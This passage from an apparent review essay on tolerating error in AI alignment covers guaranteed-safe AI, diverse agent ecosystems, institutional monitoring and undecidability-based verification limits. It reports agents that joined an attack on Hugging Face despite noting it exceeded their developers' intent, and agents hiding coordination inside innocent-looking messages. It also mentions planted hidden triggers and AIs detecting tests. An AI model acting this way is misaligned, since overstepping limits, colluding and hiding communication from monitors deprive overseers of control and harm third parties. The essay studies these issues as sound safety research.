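Carlsmith's standard narrows what counts as failure, but it is still demanding. D includes situations in which a takeover would succeed, and developers can't safely rehearse those. It may also include inputs from people trying to make the AI misbehave. Taken literally, the standard allows no exceptions, since a single takeover could be permanent. Developers can make the task easier by restricting what an AI can do and monitoring it, which Carlsmith mentions as a separate line of technical work.

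Carlsmith also explicitly limits his discussion to a sudden and probably violent event, something like a robot rebellion, and sets aside gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over many years. Companies and governments could legitimately hand more and more decisions to AIs that pass his test, and the flaws in those AIs' values would then matter again.

### Guarantees with a number attached

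Dalrymple had earlier helped propose a much stricter approach. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers may miss serious faults and an AI might detect that it is being tested. They compare AI to bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4%.

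A Guaranteed Safe AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee that depends on three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

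Suppose an AI controls a patient's insulin pump. The specification might be that blood sugar stays above a dangerously low level for 24 hours. The world model would describe how blood sugar responds to insulin, meals and exercise. The verifier would check the AI against every pattern of meals and exercise that the model allows. Without the world model, the verifier could check only which doses the AI gives for which readings, not how those doses affect the patient.

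Engineers already write specifications like this for robots and medical devices. It is harder to specify that a chatbot should never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who follows it. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore rank specifications on a scale, from no specification to one that would encode everything people might want in every context. Their approach can use limited specifications for limited tasks, so it doesn't have to wait for a complete theory of human values. They also want the acceptable level of risk to be set through collective deliberation.

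The public has barely had that discussion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm when millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely discuss extinction odds of 10%, 20% or more. The alarm began after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

A proof that the probability of harm is at most p assumes that the world model is accurate enough, that the specification covers the harms people care about, and that the system in use is the one the verifier checked. It also covers only a stated period. In the insulin example, the proof would not protect a patient whose body clears insulin much more slowly than the model allows.

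Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for errors in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most q at each step, given that it has been right so far. If the verifier has proved that the AI meets the specification for n steps according to the model, the AI will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 1 in 1,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. The actual probability may be higher, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm.

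If the proof itself allows a probability p of harm, the limit on the real risk becomes

p + 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If p is one in a million, q is one in a thousand and there are 100 steps, this comes to about 9.5%. Almost all of that comes from doubt about the world model, so a better proof would hardly reduce it.

The obvious objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. The paper gives several replies. The world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model yields a weaker guarantee. Where nobody can predict what people will do, the model can list a range of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier can check. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, that would show that accurate models of the world are possible. They also point out that every safety strategy makes assumptions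 about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

The last reply is correct, but it shows only that other approaches face the same problem. A guarantee that accounted for all the uncertainty might permit a 40% chance of harm, which would make it useless. The argument from dangerous AIs is weaker than it looks, because a dangerous AI needs to be right about only one harmful plan, while the world model has to be right about every plan the AI might choose. Even if the AI's own model of the world were accurate, people might not understand it well enough to check it. The paper concedes that accuracy and interpretability may conflict, especially in models of human behaviour.

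Dalrymple's later optimism doesn't conflict with the paper, because his 5–8% is a personal estimate of what will happen, while the p in a Guaranteed Safe AI system is a limit proved under stated assumptions. No one has proved such a limit for a general-purpose AI.

### Naming, keeping and detecting a tolerable error

All these positions need someone to say which errors are tolerable. Carlsmith comes closest to doing this in ordinary language, although people could disagree about when an AI's influence becomes illegitimate. A guarantee needs a mathematical definition of tolerable errors. MacAskill's distinction works well for flattery and for extinction, but a wide range of errors falls between them. Developers who plan to learn from failures also have to decide which failures they can accept, preferably in advance.

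The error then has to stay tolerable once the system is in use. A company may test a model on office work and later let it run a power grid, where the same fault does far more damage. Dalrymple and colleagues add that powerful AI will create unfamiliar situations, so developers should assume the inputs will change. This also affects their own proposal, which relies on a world model that can go out of date.

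Finally, people have to be able to tell when the error has become too large. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. The paper also mentions a harder case, in which someone could plant a trigger that is practically impossible to find in a model without knowing what it is. Developers can correct a gap in the safeguards as soon as users report it, but they might learn of a planted trigger only when somebody uses it.

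## The view that misalignment must be managed, not removed

Some researchers accept that no AI system will ever be perfectly aligned and conclude that safety has to come from outside the system. Hector Zenil's group at King's College London wants other AI systems to provide it. Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence wants it to come mainly from institutions.

### The argument from Gödel and Turing

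Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, with Zenil as senior author, set out the King's College group's case in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026). They begin with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A system limited to addition escapes the theorem, but they consider it too weak for general intelligence. They argue that a general AI will therefore meet statements it can't prove and fall back on rules of thumb or outside data, which makes its behaviour unpredictable. If developers add a second system to control the first, the theorem applies to the second system too.

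Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues base their other argument on Turing's halting problem. In *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI as a Contingent Solution*, they imagine an AI agent that runs another program inside itself. If the program stops, the agent's outputs settle on a constant value. If it never stops, the outputs keep changing. A method that could always tell whether an agent's outputs will settle could therefore also tell whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

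This shows that no method can predict, for every agent, whether its outputs will settle. But whether an agent settles doesn't determine whether it is misaligned. An agent that gives the same dangerous answer every time has settled, while one that writes a new harmless poem every day never does. A system can also be unpredictable in general and still obey a firm limit, so the group's inference that steering an AI is impossible doesn't follow. For example, a payment program can block every transfer above €100 even if there are truths of arithmetic it can't prove. Like the other impossibility theorems, these results limit what can be guaranteed but don't show that every powerful system is misaligned.

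### From impossibility to an ecosystem

The group proposes "agentic neurodivergence", in which developers deliberately give AI agents different objectives. One agent might maximise good outcomes, another might follow rules, and others might seek truth or novelty. The agents would have partly overlapping goals, and they would compete and cooperate without a central coordinator, since a coordinator would be one more agent that nobody could fully control. If one agent became harmful, people could side with whichever agents were closest to human interests. The idea is modelled on natural ecosystems, in which diversity is supposed to bring resilience.

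The mathematical support for this is brief. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues state that, if the agents are independent, the probability of all of them becoming harmful falls exponentially with their number. If each agent becomes harmful with probability p, all n do so with probability pⁿ. With p at 10%, the probability for five agents is 1 in 100,000.

The agents may not be independent, however. Suppose there is a probability c that a flaw in shared training data makes all of them harmful, and that otherwise they fail independently. The probability that all of them become harmful is then

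c + (1 − c)pⁿ.

If c is 1%, the total stays above 1% however many agents there are. The group's own results give some reason to worry about this. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, a longer version of the paper, that similarities between commercial models may come from shared biases in their training data.

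The calculation also assumes that disaster requires every agent to become harmful. That is true when five agents must all approve a bank transfer, so the bank is safer than with one. But if any of the five can publish instructions for making a pathogen, one harmful agent is enough. The probability that at least one of five independent agents becomes harmful is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, compared with 10% for a single agent. Diversity therefore helps only where the other agents can stop a harmful one, and the impossibility proof doesn't show that they can.

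### What the debates measured

The group ran ten debates on ethical questions, such as whether to ban factory farming and whether to restrict speech to fight misinformation. The models took turns, and each debate ended after 50 comments, after 45 minutes, or when the models began to repeat themselves. "Red agents", whose job was to provoke the others, intervened at fixed points. One set of debates used commercial models, and the other used open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. The two sets produced 1,029 comments in total.

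| | Commercial models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Participants included | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, LLaMA, Mistral | Qwen, Phi, OpenChat, StarCoder, Dolphin-Phi |
| Red agents | one human expert | two AI models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama |
| Groups of similar comments, at the peak | 5 | over 12 |
| Changes of opinion | few | many, mostly driven by the red agents |

To detect changes of opinion, the group gave each comment a stability score. The comment's meaning, compared with the recent conversation, counted for 40% of the score, and changes in its complexity and emotional tone counted for 30% each. If the score dropped below a threshold for the topic, the group counted it as a change of opinion and checked whether a red agent's comments could explain it. The measure is rough, because a model that repeated its view in a shorter, angrier comment would look less stable. The researchers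 checked a sample of debates against the scores without using outside raters.

The comparison between commercial and open models is also hard to interpret. The open models faced two AI provocateurs, while the commercial models faced one human, and Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say this probably explains the open models' greater divergence. Their list of open models also omits OpenChat, which they rank as the most easily influenced, and includes versions of LLaMA and Mistral, which they count as commercial in the debates.

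A larger problem is that the results concern only what the models wrote. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues found more varied opinions and inferred greater resilience, but no agent tried to cause harm while the others tried to stop it. They also warn that the divergence "risks misalignment if it is not controlled".

Researchers could test the value of diversity directly by giving groups of agents a shared task, such as running a simulated power grid, and instructing one agent in each group to cause a blackout. Some groups would be copies of one model and others a mixture of models, with everything else kept the same. If the mixed groups had fewer blackouts, the case for diversity would be much stronger.

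### Whether easily influenced agents are safer

King's College London describes the results as a trade-off. The commercial models were hard to push into harmful positions, but their rigidity would also make them hard to correct if they were already misaligned. The open models were easier to influence.

The debates tested only whether red agents could push models towards extreme positions, not whether a misaligned model could be brought back into alignment. Qwen and Dolphin-Phi often agreed with the red agents, although Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues report that neither model fully adopted the agents' extreme opinions.

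Influence can make an agent's choices better or worse. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) tested agents built on language models and found them typically much more sensitive than people to ordinary cues in how a choice is presented. Some cues led the agents to better payoffs and others to worse ones. More advanced reasoning models were less affected, but at a substantial cost. The safety of an easily influenced agent therefore depends on who influences it.

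This is awkward for the King's College group, which thinks AI is unlikely to develop its own intention to harm people and that the main danger is malicious human use. If so, malicious users would want easily persuaded systems.

### Whether agents fail together

For agents to keep one another in check, they must also not collude or copy one another's misconduct. In one study Großmann reports, Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared cooperative objective and let them talk privately. Some began to pursue conflicting goals without being told to collude, which lowered the group's performance. Talk of collusion didn't always lead to action, however. In another study he reports, Motwani and colleagues showed that agents can hide their coordination inside innocent-looking messages.

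The most worrying case is an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack. Agents noted that it was outside what their developers had intended, but carried on. One wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

Zenil's group could reply that all these agents came from one company, and that its proposal is meant to avoid such uniformity. That's a fair reply, but the agent in this case treated its peers' misconduct as a reason to join in. The proposed ecosystem depends on agents intervening instead, and nobody has shown that giving them different objectives would make them do so.

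### Großmann's three claims

Großmann makes three claims, each meant to hold even if the previous problem has been solved. His argument doesn't depend on diverse agents keeping one another in check.

**The target is not well defined.** People disagree about what they want from AI, and they often don't know what an action will lead to. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to another molecule, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Then a new pathogen appears that relies on a very similar interaction, and the same help becomes dangerous. If alignment depends on consequences, whether the AI was aligned depends on a fact that nobody could have known. He prefers the approach of negligence law, which judges an action by what someone could have known at the time.

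**General guarantees are unavailable.** Großmann argues that nobody can reliably build or certify a system that meets even a fixed target in open-ended use, though he makes an exception for narrow tasks. Verification has computational limits, and filters that monitor a running system have limits too. He cites Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Harmful and useful abilities can also be hard to separate. For example, a model asked to write a secure chat program might notice an unknown flaw in a popular encryption library and avoid the faulty function. Its workaround may show an attacker where the flaw is, even though the model never attacks anyone.

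**A group of aligned agents can still be misaligned.** Suppose ten hospitals each tell their own purchasing agent to keep a month's supply of a scarce drug. Every agent follows its instructions, but together they buy all the stock and an eleventh hospital gets none. In the notation used earlier, the group's loss can be above zero even when Lᵢ(x) = 0 for every agent i, because it depends on the agents' combined actions.

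Großmann cites experiments with a similar pattern. Shen and colleagues built organisations from models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic uses for Claude. The organisations met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Bajaj and colleagues found that changing the order in which agents interact can substantially alter a group's decision, even with the same models and prompts. Großmann acknowledges that these studies define alignment differently and that none of them shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

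One objection is that the hospitals chose the wrong target. If all ten agents had served every patient in the city and shared information, they might have divided the drug sensibly. Großmann replies that aligning the group moves the problem up a level, because the group must then deal with other groups, institutions and changing incentives. Großmann is right that people have to establish alignment again at each level, but this doesn't show that they can't.

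The same reasoning applies to Zenil's proposal. If the behaviour of a group doesn't follow from that of its members, the group can be harmful even when its agents are aligned, or safe even when they are misaligned. Researchers have to test the group to find out which.

### Why approximate alignment may not suffice

Großmann agrees that many applications don't need perfect behaviour, but he doubts that making failures rare solves the problem, because rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times. Systems that copy themselves could also spread a single fault, and competition may favour agents that perform well at the expense of alignment.

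These are reasons to examine a tolerance carefully, but they don't show that every tolerance is too loose. A lower failure rate still means fewer faults to spread. Whether the rate is low enough depends on how fast faults spread and how quickly people repair them.

He answers the objection that alignment only has to prevent catastrophes by arguing that people may not be able to identify catastrophic risks in advance, since small changes in a complex society can interact and grow. This makes the severity threshold s harder to choose, although some catastrophes, such as an AI helping to release a pathogen, are easy enough to name beforehand.

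### Institutions and monitoring

Großmann wants society to invest now in institutions that can withstand harm from AI, instead of waiting for a solution to alignment that may never come. Developers would assess a system's likely effects on society during training and keep monitoring its actual effects after release, since a single certificate can't cover them in advance. The people and organisations that deploy agents would remain identifiable and responsible for what the agents do.

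Großmann's best example is a public consultation. Writing hundreds of comments used to take a long time, which protected officials from having to read too many, but AI makes it quick. Each comment may be perfectly acceptable, so a developer who checks conversations one at a time could find nothing wrong. The officials can see that they are being flooded with comments, and Großmann suggests that they and the developers work together to stop it.

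Monitoring can also create problems. Großmann describes a study by Ensign and colleagues of software that predicts where crime will happen. Police sent to an area record more crime there, so the software sends even more police. This feedback loop can run out of control even if police record crime accurately wherever they go. Someone therefore has to watch how a system changes the data it later learns from.

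Großmann offers less evidence that institutions would notice harm soon enough. His proposal suits reversible damage that builds up over months. It gives little protection if Yudkowsky is right that alignment must succeed on the first critical try.

### Where this view meets the bounded view

Großmann, Zenil's group and the supporters of bounded alignment all accept that zero risk is unattainable. They differ on whether certifying a tolerance for an individual model is worthwhile. Großmann doubts that the proved limits Dalrymple and colleagues want are achievable, because he considers an accurate world model infeasible in open environments. Zenil's group goes further and calls attempts to enforce uniform alignment futile.

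Großmann thinks technical alignment should complement political and institutional measures, which leaves more room for certification than his title suggests. Similarly, testing car brakes is worthwhile even though brakes can't prevent traffic jams or reckless driving and roads also need rules and police.

Zenil's group has particular reason to want such tests, because the safety it expects from adding agents depends heavily on p, the probability that a single agent becomes harmful. If p is 90% instead of 10%, five independent agents all become harmful in 59% of cases. Anyone who wanted to rely on the ecosystem would first have to measure how often each model fails and how often the models fail together.

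## Whether checking becomes possible once some error is allowed

To rely on an imperfect AI system, people need a way to check that its errors stay within the tolerance. The best-known obstacle is a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which concerns non-trivial semantic properties of programs. A property is *semantic* if it depends on what a program computes rather than on how its code is written. For a program that runs a drug pump, "never orders a dose above 10 units" is a semantic property, while "has fewer than 500 lines" is not. A property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't.

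Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial semantic property. Brcic and Yampolskiy call the theorem an ideal tool for proving limits on deduction in AI, within its assumptions.

### From halting to harm

The proof shows that a perfect checker would also solve Turing's halting problem. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used this argument in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), with harm to people as the property. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will harm anyone. Take any program P and any input y, where running P does no harm by itself, and write a new program Q:

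1. Run P on y.
2. If P stops, do something harmful.

Q causes harm if P stops on y, and otherwise runs forever without causing harm. The checker's verdict on Q would therefore reveal whether P stops on y, so by Turing's proof the checker can't exist.

Großmann also cites the result against monitoring, because deciding whether an action will cause harm is the same problem when a monitor does it while the system is running. But the result only rules out a monitor that is always right. A monitor could still block every action it can't show to be harmless, though it may block a lot of useful work.

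### Why a tolerance alone doesn't help

A system can be acceptable without being harmless on every input, so we could require only that it do harm on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from a stated distribution. This is still a semantic property, and Rice's theorem applies to it for every ε below 1, because a program that does nothing has the property and one that always does harm lacks it.

The program Q ignores its input, so it does harm on every input if P stops and on none if P doesn't. Even a checker that could only tell a harm rate of 0% from one of 100% would solve the halting problem, so raising the tolerance from one in a billion to 99% doesn't make the checker possible.

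Letting the checker toss coins does not help. If it were right with probability at least two thirds for every program, someone could run it on every possible sequence of tosses and take the majority verdict, which would give a perfect checker that needs no coins, and that is impossible.

Random testing fails here too. A tester who runs Q on 300 inputs and sees no harm after an hour has learned very little, because P might stop a minute later. If the tester sets a one-hour limit, the test only checks for harm within that hour. That is often a reasonable property to test, but it differs from the one in the theorem.

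### A checker that may abstain

Relaxing the check so that it can return "don't know" works better. Suppose a hospital accepts software for its drug pumps only if the last instruction before the pump replaces any dose above 10 units with exactly 10. Its checker approves a program if it finds that instruction and confirms that no other part of the program can reach the pump. Otherwise it returns "don't know".

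The checker always finishes and never approves a program that can order more than 10 units. It doesn't have to analyze the rest of the program, which could contain a neural network with billions of parameters. If the rest never stops, the pump receives no order. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this checker, because the checker sometimes returns "don't know", as it does for a program that can only order 2 units but has no final limit.

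These abstentions do little harm, since a developer with a safe program can add the missing instruction and submit it again. The approach is much harder to apply when nobody can write the property as a simple limit. A dose of 8 units may kill a small child, and no single instruction at the end of a program can prevent every kind of bad medical advice.

### Building one system and judging them all

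Rice's theorem is about a judge who must rule correctly on every possible program, but the hospital's developers choose which programs to submit, so they can avoid any whose behaviour they can't prove.

For any single program, a correct checker exists, because either a checker that always answers "safe" or one that always answers "unsafe" is right about it. The difficulty is knowing which. The same distinction between one case and all cases applies to a result in *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), which uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can certify, for every agent, whether it counts as an AGI. A corollary rules out an agent with an internal procedure that does this for all agents, including itself, but doesn't rule out a particular agent having a correct proof about itself.

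De Melo, Máximo and colleagues build on this difference in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They accept that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary AI models, but point out that developers can construct infinitely many provably aligned systems from a finite set of provably aligned operations. They want developers to build alignment into a system's architecture instead of imposing it on a finished model, and they want every system to reach a final state after a finite number of steps.

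A guarantee of halting makes programs much easier to check, because a tester can run one on any chosen input and wait for the result. But a program can do harm and then halt, and some properties remain undecidable even for programs that always halt. For any program P, we can write a program R that takes a whole number n, runs P for n steps, and does harm if P has stopped by then. R halts on every input, but it does harm on some input exactly if P eventually stops. No algorithm can decide for every such R whether it is harmless on all inputs, because that would solve the halting problem.

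Relaxing the required behaviour doesn't help us check arbitrary programs, but it does help when all the programs halt and we know the input distribution. Suppose we know that 99.9% of the inputs R will receive are numbers below 10,000. We can run R on all of those numbers and work out its harm rate to within 0.1 percentage points. Perfect harmlessness is still undecidable, but we can estimate the harm rate more precisely by running R on more numbers.

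The other half of the proposal, building aligned systems from aligned operations, depends on whether the combined system stays aligned. Some properties do carry over. If no operation can send data over the internet, neither can a program made only from those operations. But a program made from operations that don't deceive anyone may still deceive people, because several true statements can be misleading together.

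### Whether most programs can be checked

Another way to narrow the scope is to ask for correct answers about only most programs. Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved in *The Halting Problem Is Decidable on a Set of Asymptotic Probability One* (2006) that an algorithm can decide halting for almost all programs in one standard model of a computer, meaning a share that approaches 100% as programs get larger.

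Their model is a Turing machine, which moves a reading head back and forth along a tape that has a left end but continues forever to the right. In a randomly chosen program, the head moves at random at first and usually falls off the left end before any of the machine's internal states repeats. The checker runs the program until the head falls off or a state repeats. If the head falls off first, the checker reports that the run has ended. Otherwise it gives no answer, which happens for a smaller and smaller share of programs as the number of states grows.

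This checker is sound and hardly ever abstains, but nearly all the programs it handles crash almost immediately, so nobody would want to run them.

Laurent Bienvenu, Damien Desfontaines and Alexander Shen proved the opposite for *optimal machines* in *Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited* (2016). A program from any other machine can be translated to run on an optimal machine by adding at most a fixed number of bits. On optimal machines, the share of programs that an algorithm gets wrong or leaves undecided does not shrink to zero.

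This is because translating a program from another machine adds a fixed number of bits. If it adds 10 bits, programs from that machine make up at least 1 in 1,024 of all programs of a given length, however long the programs get. Hard cases from the other machine therefore can't become negligible.

Each theorem is correct for its own way of counting programs. Neither is very informative about AI, because developers train systems to be useful rather than picking programs at random. A useful system might be easier or harder to check than a typical program.

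### When a check is possible but too slow

A real chatbot has limits on the length of its inputs and answers, so it always stops. Rice's theorem then no longer prevents an exact check, because in principle a tester could try every input. But if each input consists of 1,000 word fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) distinguishes safety questions that no algorithm can answer in all cases from questions about a fixed finite system that an algorithm can answer, but would take far too long to in the worst case.

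A small example shows how a tolerance affects the second kind. Suppose a system receives inputs of m bits, each 0 or 1, and does harm whenever the input makes a certain logical formula false. With three bits a, b and c, the formula might be "a or b or not c". It is false only when a and b are 0 and c is 1, so the system does harm on one of its eight inputs, or 12.5%.

Confirming that the harm rate is exactly zero means confirming that the formula is true for every input, which is a *coNP-complete* problem. One bad input proves that a system is harmful, and anyone can check that input quickly. But nobody knows how to give a short proof for every harmless system, or how to check every formula quickly. Trying every 100-bit input at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

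Tolerating some harm doesn't by itself make an exact answer easier to find. Deciding whether a formula is false on at most half of its inputs is at least as hard as deciding whether it is true on all of them, since a single bad input is no longer enough to show that the answer is no.

The problem becomes easy if the check may also be wrong occasionally and need only tell a harm rate of zero from a rate of at least ε. The tester draws n inputs at random and rejects the system if any of them leads to harm. If the true rate is at least ε, each test comes out clean with probability at most 1 − ε, so the chance that all n tests are clean is at most

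(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn).

This is no more than δ if

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the tester needs 300 tests. The number of input bits doesn't appear in the formula, so a system with 100-bit inputs needs no more tests than one with 20-bit inputs.

Greater confidence requires relatively few extra tests. Lowering δ from 5% to one in a million raises the number of tests from 300 to about 1,400. A stricter tolerance can require far more, because the number of tests grows in proportion to 1/ε. With ε at one in a billion and δ at 5%, three billion tests are needed.

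The test can also reject systems that are good enough. A system that produces harmful results 0.5% of the time is within a 1% tolerance, but it has a 78% chance of producing at least one in 300 tests. A tester who wants to accept such systems must allow a few failures and run more tests.

This assumes that the tester knows the distribution of inputs and can draw from it, that every run finishes within a time limit, and that harm is recognisable when it happens. Judging whether a piece of financial advice will ruin someone may take years, whereas a formula can be evaluated in a moment. The test also does not protect against an adversary who searches for rare harmful inputs.

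### Yao's claim that impossibility carries over

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that impossibility theorems in general still hold when some error is allowed. Its "ε-Bound Inheritance Theorem" is about the settings of a system's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. Suppose someone has proved that the perfectly safe settings have *measure zero*, meaning that they take up no volume and a setting chosen at random has zero probability of being one of them. Yao claims that if the proof meets four conditions, the settings with an error of at most ε also have measure zero, for every ε above 0.

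In the version dated 9 June 2025, the proof of this theorem doesn't work. Suppose ε is 0.01. Yao first states that the safe settings have measure zero for some stricter tolerance, say 0.001, citing a Lemma A.3 that the paper doesn't contain. He then infers that the safe settings for 0.01 also have measure zero, because they all lie inside the set for 0.001. In fact, the set for 0.001 lies inside the set for 0.01, since every setting with an error of at most 0.001 also has an error of at most 0.01. The larger set can have positive measure even if the smaller one has measure zero.

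A simple case shows that the conclusion is also false. Suppose a system has one parameter θ, which can take any value from −1 to 1, and its error is |θ|. The error is zero only at θ = 0, a single point with no length, but it is at most ε from −ε to ε, an interval of length 2ε. If ε is 0.01, a randomly chosen setting has a 1% chance of being good enough.

The same thing happens in any system that has at least one perfect setting and an ordinary parameter space. Because Yao's third condition requires the error to change continuously with the parameters, the error stays below ε at every setting close enough to a perfect one. Those settings take up some volume, so the condition counts against the theorem.

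Yao could reply that the example breaks his first condition, IC1, which requires that the original impossibility argument "never" use "the special value ε = 0". The argument that only θ = 0 is perfect does use that value. But an argument that never depends on the tolerance being zero already applies to every other tolerance, so IC1 read this way assumes what the inheritance theorem is supposed to prove. A weaker reading would leave a gap that the rest of the proof doesn't fill.

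Some impossibility results still hold when some error is allowed, as the program Q shows. Whether a theorem still holds depends on how its proof works, so each proof has to be checked separately.

Yao's own data also count against the claim that good policies have measure zero. He sampled 50,000 simple policies at random and found that 186 of them (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 0.01. He presents this as support for the claim. The result does show that good policies were rare in his sample, but if they had measure zero, a random sample would almost surely contain none.

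His separate proof that checking is coNP-complete is better founded, but it covers only tolerances below 2^(−m). There are 2^m possible inputs, so one harmful input already gives a rate of 2^(−m). A tolerance below that permits no harmful inputs, so the theorem for "small ε" is equivalent to the theorem for zero.

Yao nevertheless writes that a tolerance of one in a billion falls within the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. His proof supports the reverse, because 2^(−m) shrinks as systems become more complex and eventually falls below any fixed tolerance. One in a billion is below 2^(−m) only if m is 29 or less, and a system with 29-bit inputs has about 537 million possible inputs, which a computer could try in full. Großmann reports the result more cautiously, as a worst-case finding about stringent requirements in particular settings.

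In another of the paper's arguments, Yao constructs a policy that uses a secret key to determine when it becomes catastrophic. He claims that finding a catastrophic input would take exponential effort, but the policy is catastrophic on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would expose it with 99.9% probability.

Yao argues more convincingly that people will accept less risk as systems become able to do more damage. The acceptable ε may therefore keep falling, and each tenfold reduction requires ten times as many tests, but this doesn't make checking impossible at a fixed tolerance.

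### What Agarwal's trilemma adds

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, the first version of *No Certificate for Alignment*, builds a tolerance into the problem from the start. Every system has an alignment score from 0 to 1, and a system counts as aligned if it scores within a stated tolerance of 1. Agarwal then sets three requirements for a certificate:

- **Soundness:** the checker approves only aligned systems.
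- **Generality:** it approves every aligned system, and its approval covers every possible input.
- **Tractability:** its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

Agarwal argues that no checker can meet all three requirements, although each pair is achievable. This gives a useful map of the options.

| Requirement given up | What remains possible | Main weakness |
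|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Exact proofs about simple properties of moderate-sized networks | May take exponentially long |
| Generality | Fast proofs for a limited set of inputs | Says nothing about other inputs |
| Soundness | Statistical estimates from random tests | Sometimes approves a bad system |

The first row holds for ordinary feedforward networks, in which information passes through a fixed number of layers. For systems that can run any program, even unlimited time isn't enough, because the problem is undecidable. Agarwal cites proofs that some idealised versions of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, can run any program.

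A more serious problem with Agarwal's first version is that two of its three barriers rest on incompatible definitions of alignment. One treats alignment as a semantic property, so two networks that give the same outputs on every input must be equally aligned. The other assumes that such networks can differ in alignment because of their internal structure. The later version relies on only two barriers, one computational and one statistical.

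The statistical barrier applies only to checkers that are limited to sending inputs to a system and looking at the outputs. Agarwal proves that, in the paper's running example, a sound checker of this kind that makes n queries has a miss rate of at least 1/(2(n + 1)), or 0.5% after 99 queries. But Agarwal defines a checker as a procedure that receives the system itself, so it could also read the code or the weights. The hospital's checker in the earlier example covers every input without running the program.

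Agarwal's own experiment uses a checker that reads the weights. Agarwal trained a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The checker, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of each input and calculates, layer by layer, the widest range each neuron could produce. If the lowest possible output is at least 0.5, the checker certifies the whole region, which contains infinitely many inputs.

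The method's guarantees are correct, but the ranges it calculates can be wider than the true ones. Suppose a network subtracts a number x from itself, where x is between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but a checker that treats the two copies of x as unrelated calculates a range from −1 to 1. In the experiment, the checker certified regions of up to 49% of the target area. At 64% and above it returned "inconclusive", and for the whole area it could guarantee only an output of at least 0.0002.

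This result mostly shows the limits of one pessimistic method, though Agarwal treats it as confirmation of the trilemma. A network this small divides the plane of possible inputs into at most 529 regions, and its output follows a linear formula within each, so an exact checker could go through all of them quickly. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so it may have broken the rule in part of the area. If it did, no sound checker could have certified the whole area.

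Agarwal's most practical advice is that developers making safety claims should state which requirement they have relaxed, what the remaining guarantee covers and what falls outside it. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. Agarwal accepts the figure for OpenAI's internal test set, but notes that it sets no limit on behaviour outside that set. Agarwal also considers it meaningless to claim that a system is "99% aligned" unless someone has defined the target.

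### Inevitable hallucinations that almost never happen

Research on *hallucination*, in which a language model states something false, has produced a similar pair of results. Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli proved in *Hallucination Is Inevitable* (2024) that every computable language model must hallucinate when used as a general problem solver. They define a hallucination as any difference between the model's output and that of a computable function that gives the correct answers.

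The proof lists all the models in question and all possible input texts, then defines a correct answer for each text. For the first text, the correct answer differs from the first model's answer. For the second, it differs from the first two models' answers, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about infinitely many texts, but the proof doesn't establish how often models are wrong about the questions people actually ask.

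Atsushi Suzuki and colleagues responded in 2025 with the paper *Hallucinations Are Inevitable but Can Be Made Statistically Negligible*. They accept the earlier theorem but prove that enough training data of sufficient quality can make the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes.

The two theorems are compatible because infinitely many texts can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users send the first text on the list half the time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. A model that is right about the first 30 texts and wrong about all the others makes infinitely many mistakes, but users encounter one only about once in a billion requests.

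Allowing some error in behaviour helps more clearly here than it does under Rice's theorem, because nobody has to judge every possible program. It is enough that a model with a low error rate exists and that training can find it. However, the guarantee is only average-case, and reaching a one-in-a-billion error rate could require far more good data than anyone can collect.

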